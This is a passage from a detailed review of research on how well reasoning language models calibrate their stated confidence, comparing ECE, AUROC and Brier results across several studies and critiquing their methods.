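Every reasoning model in the table has a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than its ordinary counterpart. Higher accuracy does not explain this, because the reasoning models were less accurate on NonambigQA. Adding ECE to accuracy suggests that mean confidence on that dataset fell from about 81% for Qwen2.5-Instruct to 69% for R1-Distill, while accuracy fell by less than three points. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-Instruct assigned more than 80% of its answers to the 85% and 95% confidence classes. R1-Distill used a wider range of classes but seldom went below 55%.

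Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model was better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons across the six sets. That count is correct if only the Brier score and AUROC are considered. The three exceptions are lower AUROCs for GLM-Z1 on both maths sets and for EXAONE-Deep on the non-maths part of SuperGPQA. ECE adds a fourth exception, because R1-Distill had a higher ECE (0.105) than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.094) on the maths part of MMLU-Pro. The figures for QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking are also identical to three decimals on all six sets in the preprint's main tables, probably because of a copying error in at least one of the two rows. Without those two models, the reasoning model was better on all three measures in 20 of 24 comparisons. The exam results are weaker evidence than the factual ones because accuracy also rose, by 23 points for EXAONE on the maths part of SuperGPQA.

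The researchers attribute the exceptions to the multiple-choice format. An ordinary model tended to say 95% when its result was among the options and 85% when it had to choose the closest one. They argue that using only two levels, helped by this cue, gave ordinary models an undeserved advantage in AUROC. But using fewer levels doesn't explain the advantage. AUROC compares correct answers with incorrect ones in pairs, and merging two confidence levels turns every pair between them into a tie. If the higher level is more accurate, the correct answer had the higher confidence in most of those pairs, so merging lowers AUROC. The cue probably did help, but finding no matching option is a good reason to be less confident.

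Someone using a closed model would not get all of this improvement. R1-Distill, OR1-Preview and GLM-Z1 rarely assessed their own confidence when asked to, so the researchers inserted a sentence into the trace that made them do it, which an outside user cannot do when the trace is hidden. When the researchers removed the self-assessment from R1-Distill's traces, its AUROC was 0.763 on TriviaQA and 0.718 on NonambigQA, slightly below Qwen2.5-Instruct's. Its AUROC was also slightly lower than Qwen2.5-Instruct's when they kept the self-assessment but sampled at a temperature of 0.6 instead of always taking the most likely token. R1-Distill's ECE stayed well below Qwen2.5-Instruct's in both tests. With labelled classes, then, R1-Distill is dependably better than Qwen2.5-Instruct at calibration but hardly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones.

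Asking for a bare probability instead of a class gave nearly the opposite result:

| NonambigQA, bare probability | ECE, ordinary | ECE, reasoning | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 / R1-Distill | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| GLM-4 / GLM-Z1 | 0.217 | 0.306 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| EXAONE-3.5 / EXAONE-Deep | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.647 | 0.796 |

Most of the ECE gain disappeared, partly because the reasoning models were less accurate, but the ranking improved in every pair. All three reasoning models also ranked their answers better with bare numbers than with classes on both factual sets. GLM-Z1's AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.832 with numbers and 0.777 with classes. Yoon and colleagues consider bare numbers the worse format because calibration got worse. Bare numbers look like the better format for a user who can correct the scale afterwards using questions with known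 answers. Classes are preferable for someone who has to use the stated confidence without correcting it.

### Which parts of the trace help

To see when the improvement happens, Yoon and colleagues cut each trace at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model give its answer and confidence at each. The pattern was clearest for EXAONE-Deep on NonambigQA, where ECE fell by 0.016 and AUROC rose by 0.024 per tenth of the trace, while accuracy rose by only about 0.002. R1-Distill improved more slowly. The ordinary models did not improve steadily as they reasoned, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

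The researchers then edited R1-Distill's traces and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 made two of the edits. One removed or rephrased hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". The other removed what the paper calls non-linear reasoning (alternatives, corrections and backtracking), leaving only the steps that supported the final answer.

| Trace of R1-Distill | TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | NonambigQA: ECE | AUROC |
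|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without confidence reasoning | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without non-linear reasoning | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Accuracy was almost the same in the first four rows. Removing the non-linear reasoning raised ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly higher than with no trace. The effect on ranking is less certain. GPT-4.1 worked only on the part of the trace before the inserted confidence reasoning, so the second row is probably the fairer baseline. Compared with that row, AUROC fell by 0.029 on TriviaQA but rose by 0.010 on NonambigQA. The rejected alternatives seem mainly to hold confidence down, as one would expect, since a text that argues for only one answer would make most readers more confident in it.

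Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but improved its ranking. Yoon and colleagues again point to the small number of confidence levels, since the model now gave almost only 95% or 65%, but fewer levels alone would not raise AUROC. The ranking may have improved because many hedges are habit. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared traces that Qwen3-4B wrote for the same maths question and found that accuracy differed by only 0.01 between those that acknowledged uncertainty and those that did not. It may also have improved because GPT-4.1 used its own knowledge when editing and so wrote more firmly where the model was right. In the example that Yoon and colleagues print, the model did not recall any other country's order named after an elephant, but the edited version states that there are none.

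Ordinary models can also get some of the benefit without further training. Yoon and colleagues gave them three of R1-Distill's traces to imitate. GLM-4's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, higher than GLM-Z1's. The starting figures come from a prompt that asked for confidence in a second turn, and ordinary models mostly did better when asked in one turn. Compared with the one-turn results, imitation still improved ECE in all six cases and AUROC in five. The exception was Qwen2.5-Instruct on NonambigQA, where AUROC fell from 0.720 to 0.696. Part of the improvement may come from having any examples at all, since the ordinary prompt had none.

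Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to finished traces to make reasoning models continue, and found no consistent improvement. Podolak and Verma saw large gains from longer budgets with the same R1-Distill model, but their small budgets cut its reasoning short. The two results are consistent if most of the gain comes from letting the model finish.

### Hard problems, where accuracy rises sharply

In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), Zeng, Xuan and colleagues compared ordinary models, distilled models (trained on a stronger reasoning model's traces) and models that had a second stage of reinforcement learning. The second-stage models DeepCoder-14B and Skywork-OR1-32B started from distilled models in the same comparison, which makes the effect of the second stage easier to isolate. DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 form a third group, but they are less closely matched because R1 is not a direct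 continuation of V3.

Each model answered each of the 60 competition problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 five times and stated its confidence as a percentage. The fourth column below is the sum of accuracy and ECE.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence (at most) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary | 0.113 | 0.760 | 0.87 | 0.670 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.467 | 0.342 | 0.81 | 0.847 |
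| DeepCoder-14B, reinforcement | 0.577 | 0.222 | 0.80 | 0.873 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary | 0.097 | 0.752 | 0.85 | 0.695 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 0.657 | 0.240 | 0.90 | 0.813 |
| Skywork-32B, reinforcement | 0.513 | 0.183 | 0.70 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary | 0.230 | 0.570 | 0.80 | 0.798 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement | 0.680 | 0.136 | 0.82 | 0.942 |

Zeng and colleagues describe the change from Qwen2.5-32B to R1-Distill-32B as a large improvement in calibration, with ECE falling from 0.752 to 0.240. But if both models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence moved in the wrong direction, from about 85% to about 90%, and ECE fell only because accuracy rose by 56 points. Separately, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.813, which means R1-Distill was better at ranking its answers by confidence.

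The second stage of training shows the same pattern in the 14B group. From R1-Distill-14B to DeepCoder, ECE fell on AIME and on the other three reasoning benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, SuperGPQA and LiveBench). The sum of accuracy and ECE changed by no more than 0.01 on any of them, so the improvement attributed to reinforcement learning came almost entirely from higher accuracy. Skywork, by contrast, had a mean confidence of at most 70% on AIME, about 20 points below the distilled model, and an AUROC of 0.928.

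*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers makes models excessively confident in their wrong answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) can still fall, because the fewer wrong answers a model gives, the less its confidence in them counts towards the average. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models rewarded directly for calibration tend to state only a few different confidence values, and that right and wrong answers end up with the same ones.

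Zeng and colleagues also concluded that distillation often makes errors harder to pick out by confidence, but their AIME results show the opposite once error rates are taken into account. They based their conclusion on AUPRC-N, the area under the precision-recall curve for finding wrong answers, which fell from 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.753 for R1-Distill-32B. Random confidence scores would give an AUPRC-N equal to the share of wrong answers, which was 0.903 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.343 for R1-Distill-32B. Confidence was therefore barely better than chance at finding the ordinary model's errors, but far better than chance at finding the distilled model's.

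None of this requires reading the trace. The models returned an answer and a percentage, and the researchers queried the DeepSeek models through an interface, as an outside user would. They also tested asking for confidence in a second turn. For DeepSeek-R1, this raised ECE on five of six benchmarks, with the largest increase on SimpleQA, from 0.324 to 0.551. This is another reason to ask for the answer and the confidence in the same turn. For Qwen2.5-32B on AIME, however, the second turn lowered ECE to 0.289, from at least 0.740 with either one-turn prompt.

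### Factual questions and "I don't know"

On factual questions, Zeng and colleagues found that the smaller distilled models were worse calibrated than ordinary ones:

| ECE | Ordinary | Distilled | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 14B | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 |
| SimpleQA, 32B | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| SimpleQA, DeepSeek | 0.515 | – | 0.324 |
| FreshQA, 14B | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 |
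| FreshQA, 32B | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |
| FreshQA, DeepSeek | 0.356 | – | 0.299 |

Ranking did not worsen in the same way. AUROC hardly changed on SimpleQA and was somewhat higher for the reasoning models on FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises and questions whose answers change over time.

These ECE figures cover only the questions each model attempted, and the ordinary models attempted far fewer. Across the two sets, the ordinary 32B model left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for the distilled model and 63 for the reinforcement-trained one. The corresponding counts at 14B were 1,136, 102 and 103. In the DeepSeek group, V3 left 480 questions unanswered and R1 left 81.

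Zeng and colleagues therefore also compared the models on questions that all of them had attempted. At 32B, the ordinary and distilled models were almost equally accurate, at 17.4% and 17.5%, but the distilled model had a higher ECE, 0.640 compared with 0.591. Since accuracy was almost the same, the higher ECE reflects higher stated confidence, about 82% compared with 77%. The reinforcement-trained model's stated confidence was also about 77%.

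The ordinary models' "I don't know" replies gave users a useful warning. On questions that only the reasoning models attempted, the distilled 32B model was right 3.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% on questions that both kinds of model attempted. Where the ordinary models declined to answer, it usually gave a wrong answer with high stated confidence. ECE and AUROC don't measure this loss because they leave out unanswered questions. Reasoning may not be the cause, since the distilled models were built on the base model rather than the instruction-tuned one and may have missed the training that teaches a model to decline.

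Zeng and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with that of Yoon and colleagues, who found that the same distilled model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, was better calibrated than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on factual questions. Two differences between the studies probably matter most. Yoon and colleagues used labelled confidence classes and inserted reasoning about confidence. Much of their ECE gain on NonambigQA disappeared when they asked for bare numbers, which is close to what Zeng and colleagues did. SimpleQA is also far harder than NonambigQA, with R1-Distill getting 7% of it right compared with about half of NonambigQA. A model that seldom states a confidence below 55% will be badly calibrated on questions it nearly always gets wrong. Neither study tried both prompts on the same hard questions, so it is not clear how much each difference contributes.

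OpenAI's closed models behaved differently in 2024. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, and used it to test two early reasoning models and two ordinary ones.

| SimpleQA, % of questions | Right | Not attempted | Wrong | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.0 |
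| o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 8.7 |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 28.5 | 63.4 | 11.3 |

The o1 models declined more questions than the ordinary models. In a separate test, Wei and colleagues asked each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage. All four models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but all four overstated their confidence. o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The paper plots these results as curves but does not give an expected calibration error (ECE). In another test, based on repeated answers, o1-preview did best.

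This is weak evidence about reasoning. OpenAI did not say that o1-preview and GPT-4o share a backbone, and the question writers built some overconfidence into the test by keeping only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, had got wrong. Still, the result shows that reasoning training does not always make "I don't know" replies less frequent. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test with unanswerable questions about videos, found a similar split. Thinking made the closed Gemini 2.5 Flash decline such questions 4 to 13 points more often, while the thinking version of the open-weight Qwen3-VL declined less often than the ordinary version under standard prompts.

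### The same model with reasoning on and off

Two models from one family can differ in training data and fine-tuning as well as in whether they reason. Althoubi (2026) points out in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* that only switching reasoning on and off in a model with fixed weights isolates its effect. Qwen3-32B allows this. Its figures in the main tables of Yoon and colleagues are doubtful because of the duplicated rows, but the tests of other answer formats have separate figures. When the model chose a phrase such as "Highly likely" without a number, reasoning raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.673 to 0.778 and lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079, while accuracy rose by less than three points. On NonambigQA, AUROC rose from 0.600 to 0.710 and accuracy was almost unchanged. This is probably the cleanest evidence that reasoning itself improves stated confidence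 on factual questions.

Other comparisons from 2026 are less favourable. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3-80B graded students' answers. The two versions have separate weights, so this compares two models from the same family.

| Set of student answers | ECE, ordinary | ECE, thinking | Brier, ordinary | Brier, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.240 | 0.187 |
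| SciEntsBank | 0.126 | 0.161 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| Beetle | 0.132 | 0.198 | 0.205 | 0.233 |

On RiceChem, a set of complex chemistry explanations, accuracy rose from 71.7% for the ordinary version to 77.5% for the thinking version. The sum of accuracy and ECE barely changed, from about 0.91 to 0.92, so higher accuracy again accounts for the whole improvement in calibration. The thinking version was worse calibrated on the two sets of short answers, and the paper suggests that long reasoning may sometimes miss simple cues.

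Results for models that reason about images are also mixed. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), written reasoning lowered the ECE of Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence on three of four datasets but raised it on the fourth, OK-VQA, from 0.416 to 0.557. Gemma 3 is an ordinary model prompted to reason, so these results may not generalize to models trained to reason.

Stated confidence also does better against log-probabilities in reasoning models than in ordinary ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in the ordinary models it tested, a score based on log-probabilities consistently ranked answers better than stated confidence did. In reasoning models, stated confidence ranked them better in four of seven cases. The paper's explanation is that the probabilities of the answer tokens miss most of the uncertainty in the trace. Having only the stated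 confidence is therefore less of a disadvantage with a reasoning model than with an ordinary one.

Evidence from closed models is scarce. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the confidence that models stated before solving a question with the confidence they stated afterwards. On TriviaQA, the later confidence was hardly better calibrated. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse on TriviaQA and much worse on logic questions. A user can run a similar test on any closed model that still has a thinking switch, but should check that the switch works. Althoubi describes an earlier attempt by Bahuguna in which the provider accepted the setting but ignored it, so both conditions gave identical output. If the interface reports reasoning tokens, the user can check the count to see whether the switch had an effect.

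## Closed models, longer reasoning and confidence in wrong answers

The gains over ordinary models came mostly from open-weight models that a user would compare before choosing one. Someone who already uses a closed reasoning model instead chooses how much reasoning to pay for. Longer reasoning costs more and often gets more questions right, but it may also make the model more confident in its wrong answers.

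### Four models from early 2025

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which came out between December 2024 and February 2025. DeepSeek-R1 has open weights, but the researchers queried all four models through an API and asked each for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100. These models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how well calibrated current models are.

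All four models got more than 90% right on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on five subjects from MMLU. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on GPQA and on StrategyQA, whose questions require several unstated steps, and below 40% on SimpleQA. Stated confidence varied much less and was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers, so calibration looked good on the easy benchmarks and poor on the hard ones. Claude was the best calibrated overall, and o3-mini and Gemini were almost tied for worst.

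For each model, Mei and colleagues calculated the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the benchmarks, which was −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. A model that always states the same high confidence would get −1, because its ECE is that constant minus its accuracy. The researchers therefore treat a correlation near zero as a sign of good calibration. The correlation is a useful warning sign, but it doesn't measure the size of the error. A model whose ECE fell from 0.02 to 0.01 as its accuracy rose could get −1. Each correlation is also based on only five benchmarks, so Claude's lower ECE is better evidence of its calibration than its weaker correlation.

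Telling the models to reason step by step, or to give a confidence for each step, did not improve calibration much, presumably because they already reasoned by default. Asking for five guesses with a confidence for each lowered the calibration error of o3-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, but made Claude less accurate and worse calibrated. A user can try the five-guess request on any closed model because it needs only the visible reply.

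### What more effort does to confidence

Only Claude and o3-mini had a usable control over reasoning effort at the time. Mei and colleagues ran o3-mini at low, medium and high effort, estimated how many reasoning tokens each level used, and gave Claude matching budgets. They averaged the results for the two models.

On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut ECE by 5.5%. If both figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, mean confidence rose by about 5.3 points, about half as much as accuracy. On StrategyQA, neither accuracy nor ECE changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more, so the extra confidence was mostly unjustified. This is plausible for short factual questions, where more reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

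The researchers also separately analyzed the questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the mean stated confidence. From low to high effort, mean confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This is direct evidence that more reasoning can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, though the increase for Claude was small. Confidence in right answers may have risen by the same amount, so the result doesn't show that confidence became less useful for ranking answers.

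At high effort, the models also failed more often to give the answer and confidence in the required format, especially on GPQA, where replies contained equations and scientific notation.

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 closed models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121). The Brier score also falls when accuracy rises, so these figures alone do not show that the stated confidence improved.

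The scoring of refusals may also have affected the comparison. One of the four question types asked for a specific word from a well-known book, and OpenAI's models refused many of these questions on copyright grounds. The researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875 regardless of how the model would have answered.

### Asking the model to find flaws in its reasoning

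In the Jasper Johns example, a model wrongly answered 1961 with 75% confidence. Mei and colleagues then gave the reasoning and the answer to the model in a new session and asked it to find flaws. The model identified biographical guesses as the basis for the date, and its confidence fell to 20%. The researchers call this second pass introspective uncertainty quantification. It replaces the confidence but keeps the answer.

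The experiment compared three prompts. The neutral prompt instructed the model to think about the reasoning and state its confidence in the answer. The medium prompt added an instruction to identify flaws first. The strict prompt included that instruction too, but omitted the first-pass confidence so that the model could not simply repeat it.

Averaged over Claude, o3-mini and DeepSeek, the neutral prompt raised ECE slightly, while the medium and strict prompts lowered it. The largest improvement was on SimpleQA. Individually, DeepSeek and o3-mini improved, but Claude got worse. After the second pass, the share of Claude's confidence values between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

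One chemistry question from GPQA illustrates the difference. Both o3-mini and Claude answered it wrongly, o3-mini with 95% confidence and Claude with 90%. On the second pass, o3-mini stated 95% with the neutral prompt, 75% with the medium one and 80% with the strict one. Claude found no significant flaws and stated 95% with all three prompts.

A prompt that asks for flaws may lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. On SimpleQA, where the models were usually wrong but very confident, subtracting a fixed amount from every confidence score would cut ECE. The same subtraction could raise ECE on StrategyQA, where most answers were right, and the strict prompt did raise it slightly there. A user could make a uniform correction without running a second pass. The second pass is worthwhile only if its scores separate right answers from wrong ones better than the first scores do, which a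 lower ECE does not establish.

The second pass needs the text of the reasoning, while the other tests in the paper need only an answer and a number. Mei and colleagues left Gemini out because they could not analyse its traces well enough. When a model hid its trace, they told it to include its reasoning in the reply. In the chemistry example, o3-mini produced four short numbered steps, written as an explanation for the reader, rather than its hidden trace. o3-mini's improvement therefore suggests that a written explanation can be enough for a useful second pass. On newer closed models, a user would have to ask for a justification of the answer, since the model may refuse a request for the trace itself.

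### Two weaker pieces of evidence against long reasoning

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) reported that longer reasoning made models overconfident, but it measured a different kind of confidence. Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with their authors' confidence, from "low" to "very high". The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them. In a second test, the models guessed how the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified the evidence that various substances and exposures cause cancer.

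The label is the model's answer to a question about experts, so a model could guess "low" and be almost certain that the report says "low". The researchers did not ask how sure the models were of their guesses, so the study doesn't measure calibration in the sense of matching confidence to the chance of being right.

They varied the reasoning budget only for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Reasoning budget, climate statements | Right labels |
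|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| 64–192 tokens (best) | 45.0% |
| 768 tokens (worst) | 35.7% |
| 24,576 tokens (maximum) | 41.7% |

The early gain amounts to ten statements out of 300. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model reasoned at all, and it was 62.2% at the maximum budget. To measure overconfidence, Lacombe and colleagues converted the climate labels to a scale from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average with the experts'. The model's excess grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. It was overstating how well established the claims were, which matters to anyone who asks it about science. But a model can overstate the evidence for a claim and still give a reliable probability that its own answer is right.

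Search raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%, and the researchers concluded that access to information matters more than longer reasoning. That may be true, but the model may simply have found the labels by searching, since the IPCC reports are public and print each label right after the statement.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, asked models for confidence in their own answers, but the study is too small and inconsistent to be strong evidence. It tested two ordinary Llama models on 47 questions designed to trap a model into an error, and used prompts to elicit reasoning. Of 1,368 responses, 574 contained a usable answer and confidence score. A model that is unsure may be less likely to give a clean number, so the usable responses may overstate its confidence. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, answered only without reasoning,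 so its results cannot show any effect of reasoning length.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the reported ECE was 0.044 without reasoning, 0.104 with light reasoning, 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy. ECE was lowest with heavy reasoning, which hardly supports a warning about long traces. The numbers also conflict with the paper's formula, under which ECE cannot be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy. The reported gap with heavy reasoning was 0.245, so an ECE of 0.015 is impossible. The gaps also suggest the opposite of the paper's title. Without reasoning, accuracy was 46.1% and the gap was 49.3 points, which implies a mean confidence of about 95%. With heavy reasoning, accuracy was 73.9% and mean confidence about 98%. Confidence rose by three points and accuracy by 28, so overconfidence fell by about half.

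### Thinking on and off when false alarms are costly

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models detect unsafe prompts and responses, and how well they detect hallucinations, meaning answers that the supplied documents do not support. A filter that flags 10% of harmless messages is useless to most services, so the researchers set each cut-off to flag at most 1% of harmless texts. They then measured recall, the share of unsafe or hallucinated texts that the filter still caught.

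| Model and task | Accuracy, thinking off / on | Recall at 1% false alarms, off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, unsafe text | 76.9% / 80.6% | 40.0% / 13.8% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations | 71.9% / 83.0% | 46.5% / 35.4% |
| QwQ-32B, unsafe text | 80.4% / 80.6% | 31.7% / 8.1% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 81.4% / 85.8% | 51.8% / 39.2% |

Thinking raised accuracy and lowered recall in every row. Accuracy counts every decision at one ordinary cut-off, whereas recall at 1% depends on the highest-scoring harmless texts. After thinking, the models gave nearly certain scores to almost everything, including their false alarms. The cut-off for recall at 1% therefore had to be so high that it excluded many correctly flagged texts.

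The score in these results was the probability of the label token, such as "Unsafe", so nobody can reproduce it on a closed model that withholds log-probabilities. In a separate test on unsafe text, Chegini and colleagues also asked QwQ-32B to state its confidence as a number. Thinking raised recall from 10.0% to 15.5% with stated confidence, but lowered it from 30.6% to 16.8% with token probabilities. The study therefore gives outside users who have only the stated number no reason to switch thinking off.

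There is reason to distrust stated confidence when a filter may flag no more than 1% of harmless texts. On three of the nine sets of texts, recall was zero in both modes. Suppose the highest confidence a model states is 95%, and it gives that value to 3% of harmless texts. Flagging every text at 95% would break the 1% limit, and the model gives no higher value to use as a threshold, so the filter can flag nothing. Token probabilities avoid this problem because they vary much more finely.

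Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain helped in thinking mode. On one set of chat messages, QwQ-32B's recall rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Anyone can add that instruction to a prompt, but the researchers used token probabilities to measure its effect. Averaging the scores from the two modes also worked well, giving QwQ-32B 58.0% recall on hallucinations.

To see how the certainty arises, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the probability of "unsafe". For a harmless request for a video script about making money with AI tools, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. The average across false alarms also rose, but this is partly a selection effect, because false alarms are by definition cases where the probability ended high.

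### What rewards for right answers do to token probabilities

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, a study from Amazon by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, gives a clearer explanation for the near-certainty. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice and safety questions. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and another by supervised fine-tuning to produce the right label without reasoning. Confidence was again measured as the probability of the decision token, so this method also requires token probabilities.

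| CommonsenseQA, 1.7B model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 67.5% | 29.9 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6% | 7.4 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 73.7% | 24.4 points |

The models were already overconfident before reinforcement learning, which the paper says produces extremely overconfident models. When the researchers sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, at least 94% of the decision tokens had a probability above 0.99. For the 1.7B model, the sum of accuracy and ECE was 97% before reinforcement learning and about 98% after it. Mean confidence had therefore barely changed, and ECE fell because accuracy rose. The reward did not encourage lower confidence, and the starting models produced almost no responses with lower confidence for the training to favour.

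The comparison with supervised fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of the training method, because only the model trained by reinforcement learning reasoned before it decided. To test how much the reasoning matters, Yaldiz and colleagues took questions that a model had answered with near-certainty and replaced its reasoning with text that had been written for another question and led to a different label. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the new decision was again close to one. The decision token mostly copied the conclusion of the text before it, so its probability was the factor P(a | q, r) from the formula for a hidden trace.

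Training can reduce the problem. The researchers added a term that pushes the decision token towards equal probabilities for all options when the decision is wrong. This cut the 1.7B model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 24.4 to 16.0 points without lowering its accuracy, although the 4B model lost almost three points of accuracy. Only someone with the weights can train a model this way. For everyone else, the swap test suggests that the withheld log-probabilities of a reasoned answer would be a poor measure of confidence, at least in small models on multiple-choice questions.

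### Calibration errors of recent frontier models

The most widely reported calibration errors come from a very hard test of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes how the company asks each model for an answer and a confidence, then calculates a root-mean-square (RMS) error over groups of answers:

RMS error = √( Σₖ (nₖ / n) · (accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ)² )

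RMS calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight. It is therefore never smaller than the ECE for the same groups, and the two are not directly comparable. Accuracy plus RMS error still gives a rough upper limit on mean confidence.

When the exam first appeared, models typically scored below 10% with calibration errors above 80 points. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, tested newer models on its text-only questions, before and after correcting faulty questions and answer keys. These are the newest calibration errors for the exam that come with accuracy for several leading models:

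| Model | Original: accuracy | RMS error | Corrected: accuracy | RMS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 56 | 48.2% | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 40 | 46.8% | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 45 | 43.3% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 55 | 38.8% | 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 66 | 38.2% | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 56 | 36.4% | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 73 | 29.0% | 63 |

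Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same accuracy on the original exam, but their calibration errors differed by 16 points, so the difference must come from the confidence they stated. Claude's mean confidence was at most about 79%, which is still twice its accuracy.

On the questions that Zhai and colleagues revised, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Many of the answers it had given confidently were correct but had been marked wrong because the answer key was faulty. The corrected figures may somewhat overstate the model's performance, because the reviewers relied partly on answers from several frontier models. The exam also makes models look worse than they would on ordinary questions, because contributors could submit only questions that several models had already answered incorrectly.

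Newer models are more accurate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports a score of 53% for Claude Fable 5, even though it refused 9% of the questions. The errors in the table may therefore overstate the problem for the latest models.

Results on other tests vary widely, even for the same model. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5 on a test about mathematical proofs. Claude's accuracy was 41%, so its mean confidence was at most about 54%. On Humanity's Last Exam, its calibration error was 55 points and its accuracy was 30%. Both tests were hard for Claude, but it was far better calibrated on the proofs, even allowing for the different measures of error.

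In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. It and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores among the models, both 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, and a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored 0.143, so its stated confidence carried some information about which answers were right. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question beat constant confidence by a wider margin. The volunteer got only 70.5% right, for which a constant confidence would have scored 0.208, but scored 0.105.

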